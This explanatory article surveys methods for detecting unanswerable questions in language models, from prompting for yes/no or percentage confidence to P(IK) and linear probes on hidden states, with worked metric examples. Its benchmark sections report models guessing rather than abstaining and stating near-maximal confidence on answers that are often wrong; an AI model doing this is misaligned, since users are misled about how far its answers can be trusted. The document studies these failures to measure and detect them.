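# Detecting unanswerable questions: classifiers on a model's hidden states compared with asking the model

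## What an unanswerable question is and how detectors are scored

When a language model is given text that ends in a question, it usually continues with an answer, whether or not a correct one exists. A question is *unanswerable* when nobody could answer it correctly from the information available. The model should then abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the question has no answer.

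Given a passage and a question, a detector must output 1 if the passage lacks the information needed to answer the question, and 0 if it has it. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) illustrates this task with a Google query, "when did the nba add the three point line?", paired with a paragraph about the National Professional Soccer League II, an indoor soccer league that gave two points for most goals and had its own three-point line. The paragraph repeats the most distinctive phrase in the query but does not contain the date.

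The two main ways to detect unanswerable questions are to ask the model whether it can answer and to train a small classifier on the numbers the model computes while it processes the question. The two methods often disagree about the same question, and explaining why requires a careful definition of "unanswerable".

### Reasons a question has no answer

The NBA question is unanswerable here because the soccer paragraph doesn't contain the answer. *AmbigQA* (2020), a dataset of ambiguous questions, lists the answer as June 1979, so a document with that information would make the question answerable. The label "unanswerable" therefore applies to the question paired with this paragraph, not to the question alone.

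Other questions omit a quantity that the answer depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes a question from a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The dose can't be calculated without the dog's weight. Some questions, such as those about future events or unsolved problems, have no known answer, and extra detail would not help. A false-premise question assumes something untrue. If someone asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, the useful reply is that leopards have no wings.

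The boundaries between these classes are not sharp. Kirichenko and colleagues add questions whose answer depends on personal viewpoint, questions whose answer may have changed since the model's training, and questions whose intent is unclear, and they warn that their categories overlap. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) annotates 800 unanswerable real queries in six languages. For some, the answer was on the web, but the system had failed to retrieve an article containing it. Others were invalid because the query was ill-defined or rested on a false premise. An assistant that searches the web should handle the two kinds differently, because searching again can help only with the first.

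An unanswerable question is different from a question whose answer the model does not know. "What is the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton?" has an answer, 24.8, which a chemical engineer could look up. A model that gets it wrong lacks knowledge that a better-informed model would have. Whether a question is unanswerable depends on the question and the material supplied with it, not on what a particular model knows. A model may well have learned the date of the NBA's three-point line, but the question about it is still unanswerable from the soccer paragraph. A detector trained to recognize unanswerable questions may in practice be detecting the model's ignorance, or the reverse.

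### Tokens, layers and output scores

A model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. In both models that Lavi and colleagues studied, for example, "unanswerable" begins with the token "un". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of *layers*. Each layer updates the list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. Llama-3-8B, one of the two models and small by current standards, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 hidden states.

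After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a raw output score for every token in its vocabulary. If $z_t$ is the score for token $t$, the probability that $t$ comes next is

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model picks a token on the basis of these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. So there is a moment, after the model has processed the soccer paragraph and the NBA question and before the first word of any reply, when the hidden states already reflect the whole problem. A classifier can work from them there. Someone who asks the model in words has only what comes out at the end: the scores and the text.

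### The datasets

Seven datasets come up again and again in this research.

- SQuAD 2.0 contains questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, more than 50,000 of them unanswerable. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had crowdworkers write the unanswerable ones to look like the answerable ones.
- Natural Questions contains real Google queries, each with a Wikipedia article. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, made unanswerable pairs from it by matching a query with the wrong paragraph of its article.
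- MuSiQue contains questions that need several facts from several paragraphs. In the unanswerable ones, at least one of the necessary paragraphs is missing.
- SelfAware contains 1,032 unanswerable questions from sites such as Quora, and 2,337 answerable ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) describes how three annotators had to agree on every unanswerable question.
- CREPE contains questions that people posted on Reddit, with labels for those that rest on a false premise.
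- SUM, short for Synthetic Unanswerable Math, contains mathematics problems altered so that they no longer have a definite answer.
- UMWP, short for Unanswerable Math Word Problems, does the same for word problems from older mathematics datasets.

What a good score on a dataset means depends on how its unanswerable questions were made. For Natural Questions, Slobodkin and colleagues used a separate program to measure how close each paragraph was in meaning to the question, then chose the closest one that annotators had not marked as containing the answer. A question about basketball can therefore be paired with a paragraph about soccer that mentions a three-point line. A detector that only checks whether the passage and question share a topic fails on such pairs.

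Kirichenko and colleagues considered this version of Natural Questions for their own benchmark but left it out because many of the queries could be answered without any passage. A model that replies "1979" to the NBA question, for example, fails the test even though its answer is true. Answering this way counts as an error for an assistant that must stick to a company's documents, but hardly at all for a general chatbot.

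They left out SelfAware for another reason. Its questions span several kinds of unanswerability but are not labeled by kind, so readers cannot tell from a detector's score on SelfAware alone which kinds it catches.

### Precision, recall and the threshold

Most detectors produce a number for each question, higher when the question looks less answerable. To act on that number somebody has to fix a *threshold*, and the detector flags every question that scores above it. Suppose a test set has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and that at some threshold the counts come out like this:

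| | Unanswerable | Answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 60 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable: 80 of 120, or 0.67. *Recall* is the share of unanswerable questions that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80. The *F1 score* combines the two, and is high only when both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.73$$

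Suppose we raise the threshold, changing nothing else, and the detector now flags 60 unanswerable questions and 10 answerable ones. Precision rises to 0.86, recall falls to 0.60 and F1 falls to 0.71, so the lower threshold is slightly better by F1. Lavi and colleagues use a different rule. They plot the share of unanswerable questions flagged against the share of answerable questions flagged, and choose the threshold closest to the ideal point, where the detector flags every unanswerable question and no answerable one. By that rule the higher threshold is better, at a distance of 0.41 from the ideal compared with 0.45 for the lower one.

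*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random unanswerable question scores above a random answerable one. If three unanswerable questions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three answerable ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the unanswerable question scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A detector can rank questions well on a new dataset and still classify them badly because the old threshold is now too high or too low, which lowers F1 but not AUROC.

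F1 also depends on the proportion of unanswerable questions in the test set. Slobodkin and colleagues report F1 with "unanswerable" as the class to find, and their Natural Questions test set has 7,719 unanswerable questions and 3,489 answerable ones. A rule that flagged every question as unanswerable would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.69 and an F1 of 0.82 on that set. The same rule would get an F1 of 0.67 on their SQuAD 2.0 test set, where the classes are almost equal, and 0.57 on MuSiQue. An F1 of 0.85 is therefore well above this baseline on MuSiQue but only slightly above it on Natural Questions. Lavi and colleagues guard against this by using equal numbers of each class. They also report a *macro-average* F1, which is the mean of the F1 for finding unanswerable questions and the F1 for finding answerable ones. With equal classes, the rule that flags everything gets only 0.33 on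 that measure.

Outside a test set, answerable questions usually outnumber unanswerable ones. If 50 of every 1,000 questions to an assistant were unanswerable, the detector in the table would flag 40 of them, along with 380 answerable questions. Its recall would still be 0.80, but its precision would be below 0.10.

### How often models answer anyway

AbstentionBench is the broadest measurement of the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta shortlisted 82 existing datasets, kept those in which at least some questions call for abstention, and built three more by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems. The resulting benchmark has 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions. They put the questions to 20 models and had another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judge whether each reply was an abstention. They counted a reply as an abstention if it said "I don't know", expressed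 real uncertainty, or pointed out what was wrong with the question.

The best model on average, Qwen 2.5 32B, had a recall of 0.71, which means that it gave a definite answer to more than a quarter of the questions it should have declined. GPT-4o had a recall of 0.69 and OpenAI's o1 had 0.66. Recall varied widely between datasets. Models were nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 had a recall of 0.66 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion. Precision was close to 1 on most datasets, so the models rarely declined a question they should have answered.

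Training for step-by-step reasoning lowered recall in a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Recall fell from 0.66 to 0.46 in one pair and from 0.71 to 0.43 in the other, an average loss of 24 points, while accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly in both. Recall fell even in mathematics, the subject for which such training is most intensive. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that described when to abstain restored some of the recall with little loss of precision.

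The exact values are somewhat uncertain because the judge makes mistakes. On a hand-labelled sample, it missed 17% of the real abstentions, and 14% of the replies it marked as abstentions were not. The gap between reasoning models and the models they were built from is too large for these errors to explain. A bigger limitation is that the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

For current models the best-known figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and it measures something else: missing knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of difficult factual questions, the coal coke question among them, each with a single correct answer. The model gets no passage and no search tool, and its instructions are to answer only if confident. None of the questions is unanswerable in the sense used here. But the test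 does record how often a model guesses when it should abstain, and it does so with a simple ratio:

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The firm calls this the hallucination rate. In the first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 81% and Grok 4 had 64%, though they tied for the highest accuracy, 39%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The next month, the firm removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so later figures are not comparable with these.

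Guessing rates on the revised test vary widely between leading models. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%, the firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which together with its guessing rate implies that it got about 59% of all the questions right and 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the list, with 68% right, but its net score was 46. This implies that it got about 22% wrong, roughly two thirds of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

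## Asking the model whether it can answer

The AA-Omniscience results show that permission to abstain is not enough by itself. Someone who wants a warning before a wrong answer can also ask the model directly, in several ways, whether the question is answerable.

| Prompt | What goes in | What the detector reads | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | The question, plus permission to reply "unanswerable" | Whether the reply is an abstention | None beyond the reply |
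| Yes/no | The question, plus "can you answer this?" | The word YES or NO, or the scores behind it | One, or none if only the scores matter |
| Percentage | The question, plus a request for an answer and a confidence | A number from 0 to 100 | A few beyond the answer |
| Reasoning first | The question, plus a request to explain before giving a verdict | The verdict at the end | Tens to hundreds |
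| Majority vote | Any of these prompts, sent several times | The most common verdict | The cost of one call times the number of calls |

### Hints and yes/no questions

A hint prompt still asks the model to answer the question, but tells it what to reply if it can't. For the NBA question, the prompt would contain the soccer paragraph, the query, and a sentence such as "If the passage does not contain the answer, reply 'unanswerable'." A short program can then search the reply for that word. Slobodkin and colleagues found that the hint makes models abstain more often, but Lavi and colleagues still detected more unanswerable questions with classifiers on hidden states than with a prompt of this kind. A hint prompt also produces no score, so if it flags too few questions, users can't adjust a threshold and can only reword the prompt.

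Models may also underuse an option to decline. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and their largest, 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Including twenty worked examples in the prompt did not help.

A self-classification prompt asks only about answerability, but it can ask about it in two ways. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, ask the model to reply "Yes" or "No" according to whether it is capable of answering accurately. A prompt can instead ask whether the supplied document contains the answer. For the NBA question, a model that remembers June 1979 should reply "Yes" to the first prompt and "No" to the second, so only the second tests answerability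 from the passage.

The model need not write anything for this to work. After it has processed the prompt, it already has a raw output score for each word, $z_{\text{YES}}$ and $z_{\text{NO}}$. Chen and colleagues ignore the rest of the vocabulary and turn these two scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{YES}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{YES}}}}{e^{z_{\text{YES}}} + e^{z_{\text{NO}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}})}}$$

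The *answer margin* is the difference $z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$. With scores of 3.1 and 1.9, the margin is 1.2 and P(YES) is 0.77. Reading only the YES or NO that the model writes amounts to using a threshold of zero on the margin, and a different threshold may work better.

### Stated confidence

Researchers also ask models for a confidence percentage, which looks more informative than a single word. They usually request the answer and the confidence together, then extract the number from the reply. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) instead measures the probability that the model assigns to each percentage from 0% to 100%, which gives a distribution. It finds that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer appears as the user's.

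*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a confidence score can be good. It is *calibrated* if answers with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. It *discriminates* if correct answers get higher confidence than incorrect ones. A model that writes "60%" after every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust.

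Small models state nearly the same confidence for every question, and it is much too high. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and prompted them to answer, then state a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of a model's usable replies gave a confidence of 95 or more, with individual models ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%. Two models never gave a confidence below 50 in more than 500 questions. Most of the models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly.

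In that study, the AUROC for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. This modest ranking ability came from the few replies below the ceiling, because no threshold can separate questions that have the same score.

Cacioli also tried words instead of numbers, with ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This worked worse, and five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. The cause may be the particular wording of the prompt, which told the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" without explanation. Still, the result shows that asking a model for its confidence can disrupt the answer itself.

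Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested directly whether different wordings measure the same thing. They gave 3,000 factual and mathematical questions to each of five Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and asked for confidence in three formats:

- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from CERTAIN to NO_IDEA
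- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a correct answer, minus 2 for an incorrect one and 0 for a pass.

If these formats measured one underlying confidence, they would rank the questions in roughly the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no relation. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as interchangeable. The correlation was 0.126 between the number and the labels, 0.247 between the labels and the choice, and −0.069 between the number and the choice.

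The models' choices to pass also contradict their stated numbers. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, giving it earns $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, so a model should pass only when $p$ is below two thirds. The models stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, and in 26.8% of those they passed when they had the option.

Even when the format is fixed, small details change the confidence a model states. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters an answer and had them write only the probability that it was correct. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings of the answer, the models gave the dataset's reference spelling 0.114 more confidence than another correct spelling. Across the study's four datasets, they gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. They gave the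 wrong answer higher confidence in 22% of pairs and rated the two answers equally in another 46%.

Output scores have the same problem as written numbers. Kim and Kang also computed the probability that each model assigned to the tokens of its answer. When the prompt contained only the question, this probability separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.568. With the prompt that originally produced the answer, the AUROC was 0.757, and the average probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732. A threshold chosen under one prompt could therefore flag almost everything or almost nothing under another.

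Other evidence suggests that rewording the request has little effect on stated confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a robustness score of 0.913 for stated confidence when the wording of the request changes, though it found more problems with verbal scales and with models of up to 32 billion parameters. This result can be reconciled with the others, because a model that writes "95%" after every answer would also score high on robustness. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested only two wordings of a self-checking prompt and found that the effect of wording varied by task. The effect was clearest on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

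Training can make a model's stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in one study it also lowered accuracy. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli studied Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and got 57.2% right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554. Cacioli had the model answer each training question ten times, then trained it to state a confidence that matched how many of the ten answers were correct. A first attempt failed because a filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. Without the filter, AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions, but accuracy fell to 49.7% and nearly all the confidence values the model stated were 5% or 95%.

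These models are small and nearly all the questions have answers, so the results show how poorly stated confidence reflects missing knowledge in models of this size. They don't measure how accurately a leading model of late 2026 reports whether a passage contains an answer, which is a different and possibly easier task.

### Reasoning first, and voting

A longer prompt can define what counts as answerable and ask for reasons before the verdict. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a system for checking claims against documents, uses such a prompt. The model must output 1 if the document states or directly implies the answer. It must output 0 if the document covers the topic but lacks the specific detail, as in the soccer paragraph. It must also output 0 if the document gives only a partial answer or if the model is unsure. This last rule acts like a threshold by making the model flag more questions, but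 nobody can predict how many more.

It is less clear whether the reasoning itself helps. *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier work on confusing questions, in which step-by-step reasoning gave inconsistent gains, while adding more worked examples to the prompt helped steadily. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning made models abstain less, but training changes the model itself, so this result doesn't settle what happens when an ordinary model explains its verdict. The length of the reasoning may be informative. In Cacioli's trivia study, the one reasoning model among the seven tested stated lower confidence when its reasoning was longer, perhaps simply because harder questions take longer.

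Sampling makes verdicts vary from call to call, and a majority vote smooths out the variation. Peng and colleagues ask a model several times to check, with an explanation, whether a question is out of scope for a document, and they keep the most common verdict. If each call is independently correct with probability 0.6, a vote over five calls is correct with probability 0.68. But if each call is correct with probability 0.4, the vote is correct with probability 0.32, which is worse than a single call. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect for answers rather than verdicts. With small models, voting over 64 samples did worse than a single sample on most of the hard science problems. Voting removes random errors but reinforces systematic ones, so a model that consistently mistakes the soccer paragraph for a source on the NBA will usually still do so after a vote.

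A related method checks whether a model's repeated answers to a question agree, instead of asking the model whether it can answer. Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 842 questions and compared two measures of confidence: how often the answers agreed and how confident the model said it was. Agreement had twice the *resolution*, a measure of how much accuracy differs between questions with high and low scores, but took about ten times as much computation.

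*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only two answers. The model answers a question that requires several facts, then answers it again through a series of simpler questions, and abstains if the results differ. Across nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this method detected wrong answers better than the standard methods in the comparison. In some tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct answers were more than 50 times as common when the two results agreed as when they differed. This ratio shows that the method seldom discards a correct answer, but it doesn't show that the method catches most of the wrong ones. The experiment also relied on simpler questions that people had checked by hand, which an assistant would not have in ordinary use.

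Agreement among repeated answers can miss an unanswerable question when the answer must come from a given passage. A model that learned in training that the NBA adopted the three-point line in 1979 will answer "1979" every time, even when the passage doesn't support it.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of this research builds on two methods that Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. They worked mainly with models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters that had been trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants.

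*P(True)* is the probability a model gives that a particular answer is correct. To measure it, researchers have the model answer a question, then show it the question and the proposed answer in a second prompt with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read the probability it assigns to (A). This requires no extra training. The scores clustered near 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, but were reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples, and answers that then scored above 50% were correct much more often than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped further on tasks with short answers, but less on code and mathematics problems.

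P(True) comes too late to prevent an answer, because the model has to produce one first. *P(IK)*, short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly, and it is available before any answer exists. It did require training, in four steps:

1. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and checked them. A question with 20 correct answers entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".
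2. They added a new output to the model, a *value head*, which turns a hidden state into a single probability.
3. They trained the new output and the rest of the model together to predict the labels from the hidden state of the question's last token.
4. For a new question, they read the probability at the last token, with no generated text at all.

P(IK) lies between the two kinds of detector. Like a probe, it is a trained function of a hidden state, but its training altered the whole model, which a probe's does not. The researchers also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, in steps of ten. They hoped worked examples would help this version on new tasks, but set it aside after seeing no major gains in early experiments.

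The main test was whether P(IK) would work on tasks it had not been trained on. The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model. AUROC here measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A constant prediction of 50% would score 0.25.

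| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on all tasks except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 |
| LAMBADA (completing a story passage) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its probabilities were inaccurate. Training on arithmetic as well cut the Brier score there from 0.194 to 0.042. On LAMBADA, both its ranking and its probabilities were poor, and it did far worse than a constant 50%. It gave low probabilities to nearly every passage, including the many that the model could complete, so a threshold from the trivia questions would have been useless there.

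P(IK) responded to supplied text, although its training questions came without any. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) on trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones. This is close to detecting whether a passage answers a question, but all the articles were relevant. The closest test of misleading text used hints for math problems. Hints that belonged to other problems lowered P(IK), while hints with faulty reasoning partly misled the model.

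Kadavath and colleagues also checked whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or just how difficult a question is for any model. They trained P(IK) for two models of the same size that had learned from different data, then compared their scores on questions that only one of them answered correctly. On questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B got right, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model averaged only about six percentage points higher on the questions that it alone got right, so general difficulty probably accounts for much of the signal. Success on trivia also doesn't show that P(IK) would catch questions that nobody can answer, such as those in SelfAware, or the false premises in CREPE.

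### Query-Level Uncertainty

Chen and colleagues wanted a score that, like P(IK), is computed before the model answers, but that requires no training. They start from the yes/no question's P(YES), which uses only the last token's hidden state at the last layer. Their method, *Internal Confidence*, applies the same calculation to other hidden states.

The model processes the yes/no prompt once. At each layer, and for each of the last few tokens, the method takes the hidden state and converts it into scores for YES and NO as if it were the final one. This gives a grid of P(YES) values, one for each combination of layer and token. The method takes a weighted average over layers for each token, then a weighted average over tokens. In both steps the weight falls with distance $d$ from the last position:

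$$w_d = \frac{e^{-\alpha d^2}}{\sum_{d'} e^{-\alpha d'^2}}$$

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ throughout. With this setting, the formula gives the last layer about 72% of the weight, the layer before it 27%, and all the others together about 1%. Tokens are weighted the same way. Although the method covers the whole grid, about 97% of the score comes from the four hidden states of the last two tokens at the last two layers.

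They tested it on trivia, science questions and math word problems, and counted a question as answerable if the model got it right. The target is thus the model's knowledge or ability, as with P(IK). Average AUROC over the three datasets was as follows:

| Model | P(YES), last layer and token | P(YES), plain average of the grid | Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.598 | 0.574 | 0.598 |
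| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.555 | 0.617 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.671 |

The weighting helped the two larger models and made no difference to the smallest. None of the scores is high. The method's main advantage is speed. On the math problems, it took Qwen 0.3 seconds per question, while methods that generate one or more answers first took about 10 to 180 seconds. The method's AUROC on those problems was 0.668, compared with 0.685 for the best of the slower methods. The gap was wider on trivia, where the scores were 0.719 and 0.781.

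The best layer for reading the signal also varies by dataset. It was lower for the math problems than for trivia, and often near the middle of the network for TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, the ordinary P(YES) had an AUROC of 0.396 for Phi and 0.433 for Llama. Both are below 0.5, so the models tended to give YES a higher probability on questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right. Chen and colleagues raised these scores to 0.564 and 0.632 by reading from a better layer, but they needed 100 labelled questions to find it.

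## Training a linear classifier on hidden states

Even when Chen and colleagues chose a better layer, they still used the model's own scores for YES and NO to interpret it. Researchers with a few hundred labelled questions can instead train a *probe*, a small classifier that learns from the labels what to look for in the hidden state. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged.

### From labelled questions to a probability

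Building a probe takes six steps:

1. Collect questions with the label 1 for unanswerable or 0 for answerable, and set some of them aside for testing.
2. Put each question into a prompt, with its passage if it has one, and run the model on the prompt once.
3. Save the hidden state at one layer and one token. Call this vector $h$.
4. Find a list of weights $w$, one for each number in $h$, and a constant $b$, so that $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is high for unanswerable questions and low for answerable ones.
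5. Choose a threshold for $p$.
6. Run the model and the probe on the questions set aside, and count the errors.

The fourth step is *logistic regression*. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results to get $w \cdot h$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ then turns this sum into a probability, as it turned the answer margin into P(YES).

Suppose that a hidden state had only two numbers, and that four training questions gave these values:

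| Question | Label | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $w \cdot h + b$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |

No cutoff on $h_1$ alone separates the classes, because D's value lies between A's and B's. A cutoff on $h_2$ fails for a similar reason. But $h_1$ is larger than $h_2$ for both unanswerable questions and smaller for both answerable ones, so the weights $w = (2, -2)$ with $b = 0$ separate the two classes. A new question at (2.5, 2.1) gets a sum of 0.8 and a probability of 0.69. Another at (3.0, 3.4) gets a sum of −0.8 and a probability of 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the first new question, and 0.3 flags both.

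A yes/no prompt works similarly. The model computes its scores for YES and NO as weighted sums of the last hidden state, so the margin between them is also a weighted sum. Those weights come from the model's general training, while a probe's weights come from examples of answerable and unanswerable questions.

To find the weights, a computer minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

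where $y_i$ is the label of question $i$ and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. On its own, it would never let the weights settle in the example. Weights of (5, −5) give the right labels a probability of 0.993, and weights of (10, −10) give them 0.99995, so larger weights always look better. The second part, the *regularization* penalty, stops this growth. With $\lambda = 0.015$ the best weights are about (2, −2). With $\lambda = 0.1$ they shrink to about (0.78, −0.78), and the probabilities for the training questions move to 0.69 and 0.31.

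Regularization matters much more with real hidden states. A probe on Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights. With only 800 training questions, some set of weights will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, had this problem with 784 questions and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, and solved it by using principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 16 directions along which the hidden states vary most, then fitting only 16 weights. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, kept all the numbers and tuned the strength of the penalty instead. Both studies first *standardized* each number, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the penalty treats numbers on different scales alike.

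### Choosing the token and the layer

Most probes for unanswerable questions use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Kazei explains that this is the only prompt token whose hidden state can reflect the whole passage and question, and that the reply has not yet affected it. Once the model starts writing, its hidden states mix what it computed about the question with the words it has already produced.

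Which token's hidden state to use depends on the classifier's purpose. To judge whether a finished answer is correct, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) uses the hidden states of tokens in and around the exact answer, such as a date within a longer sentence. Some detectors for out-of-scope questions append a special token to the prompt and use its hidden state.

No equally good rule exists for choosing the layer. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared all the layers of three models on a broad set of text tasks. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer, often near the middle of the network, beat the last one. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) also found intermediate layers that beat the last one in newer Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. But Kazei's results for Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, show that the best layer depends on what the probe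 predicts. Layer 18 was best for predicting whether an answer would be correct. The last layer was best for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, perhaps because refusing depends mainly on which words come next.

Which layer scores best can also be due to chance. On a subset of 153 obscure questions, Kazei's probe was most accurate at layer 7, but accuracy varied so much between parts of the data that every layer from 1 to 28 was within the margin of error. The result is therefore not evidence that layer 7 works better than the others.

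### Why the test data must play no part

If a researcher tries every layer on the test questions and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck. If 29 probes, one per layer, all guessed at random on 200 test questions, each would be right about 50% of the time, but the highest score among them would average about 57%. The real effect is usually smaller, because neighboring layers make similar errors, but it always pushes the score up.

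Splitting the labelled questions three ways keeps the choice of layer separate from the final test. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied a task in which the prompt assigns a job to each of eight people or things and then asks for one of the assignments. They fitted probes at every layer on a third of 600 examples and used the second third to choose the layer. They then refitted the chosen probe on both thirds and tested it on the last one. In 10 of their 16 models, the chosen layer changed when they repeated the procedure with different random splits, so choosing it on the test data could easily have inflated the score by chance.

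*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that choosing a language model's best layer on the test data inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of brain recordings, found a larger inflation, averaging 0.034 and reaching 0.191 in one case. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the last one only because the researchers had chosen it on the test data. An inflation of 0.02 is small compared with the difference between a good detector and guessing, but it could easily change whether a probe or a prompt scores higher when the two are close.

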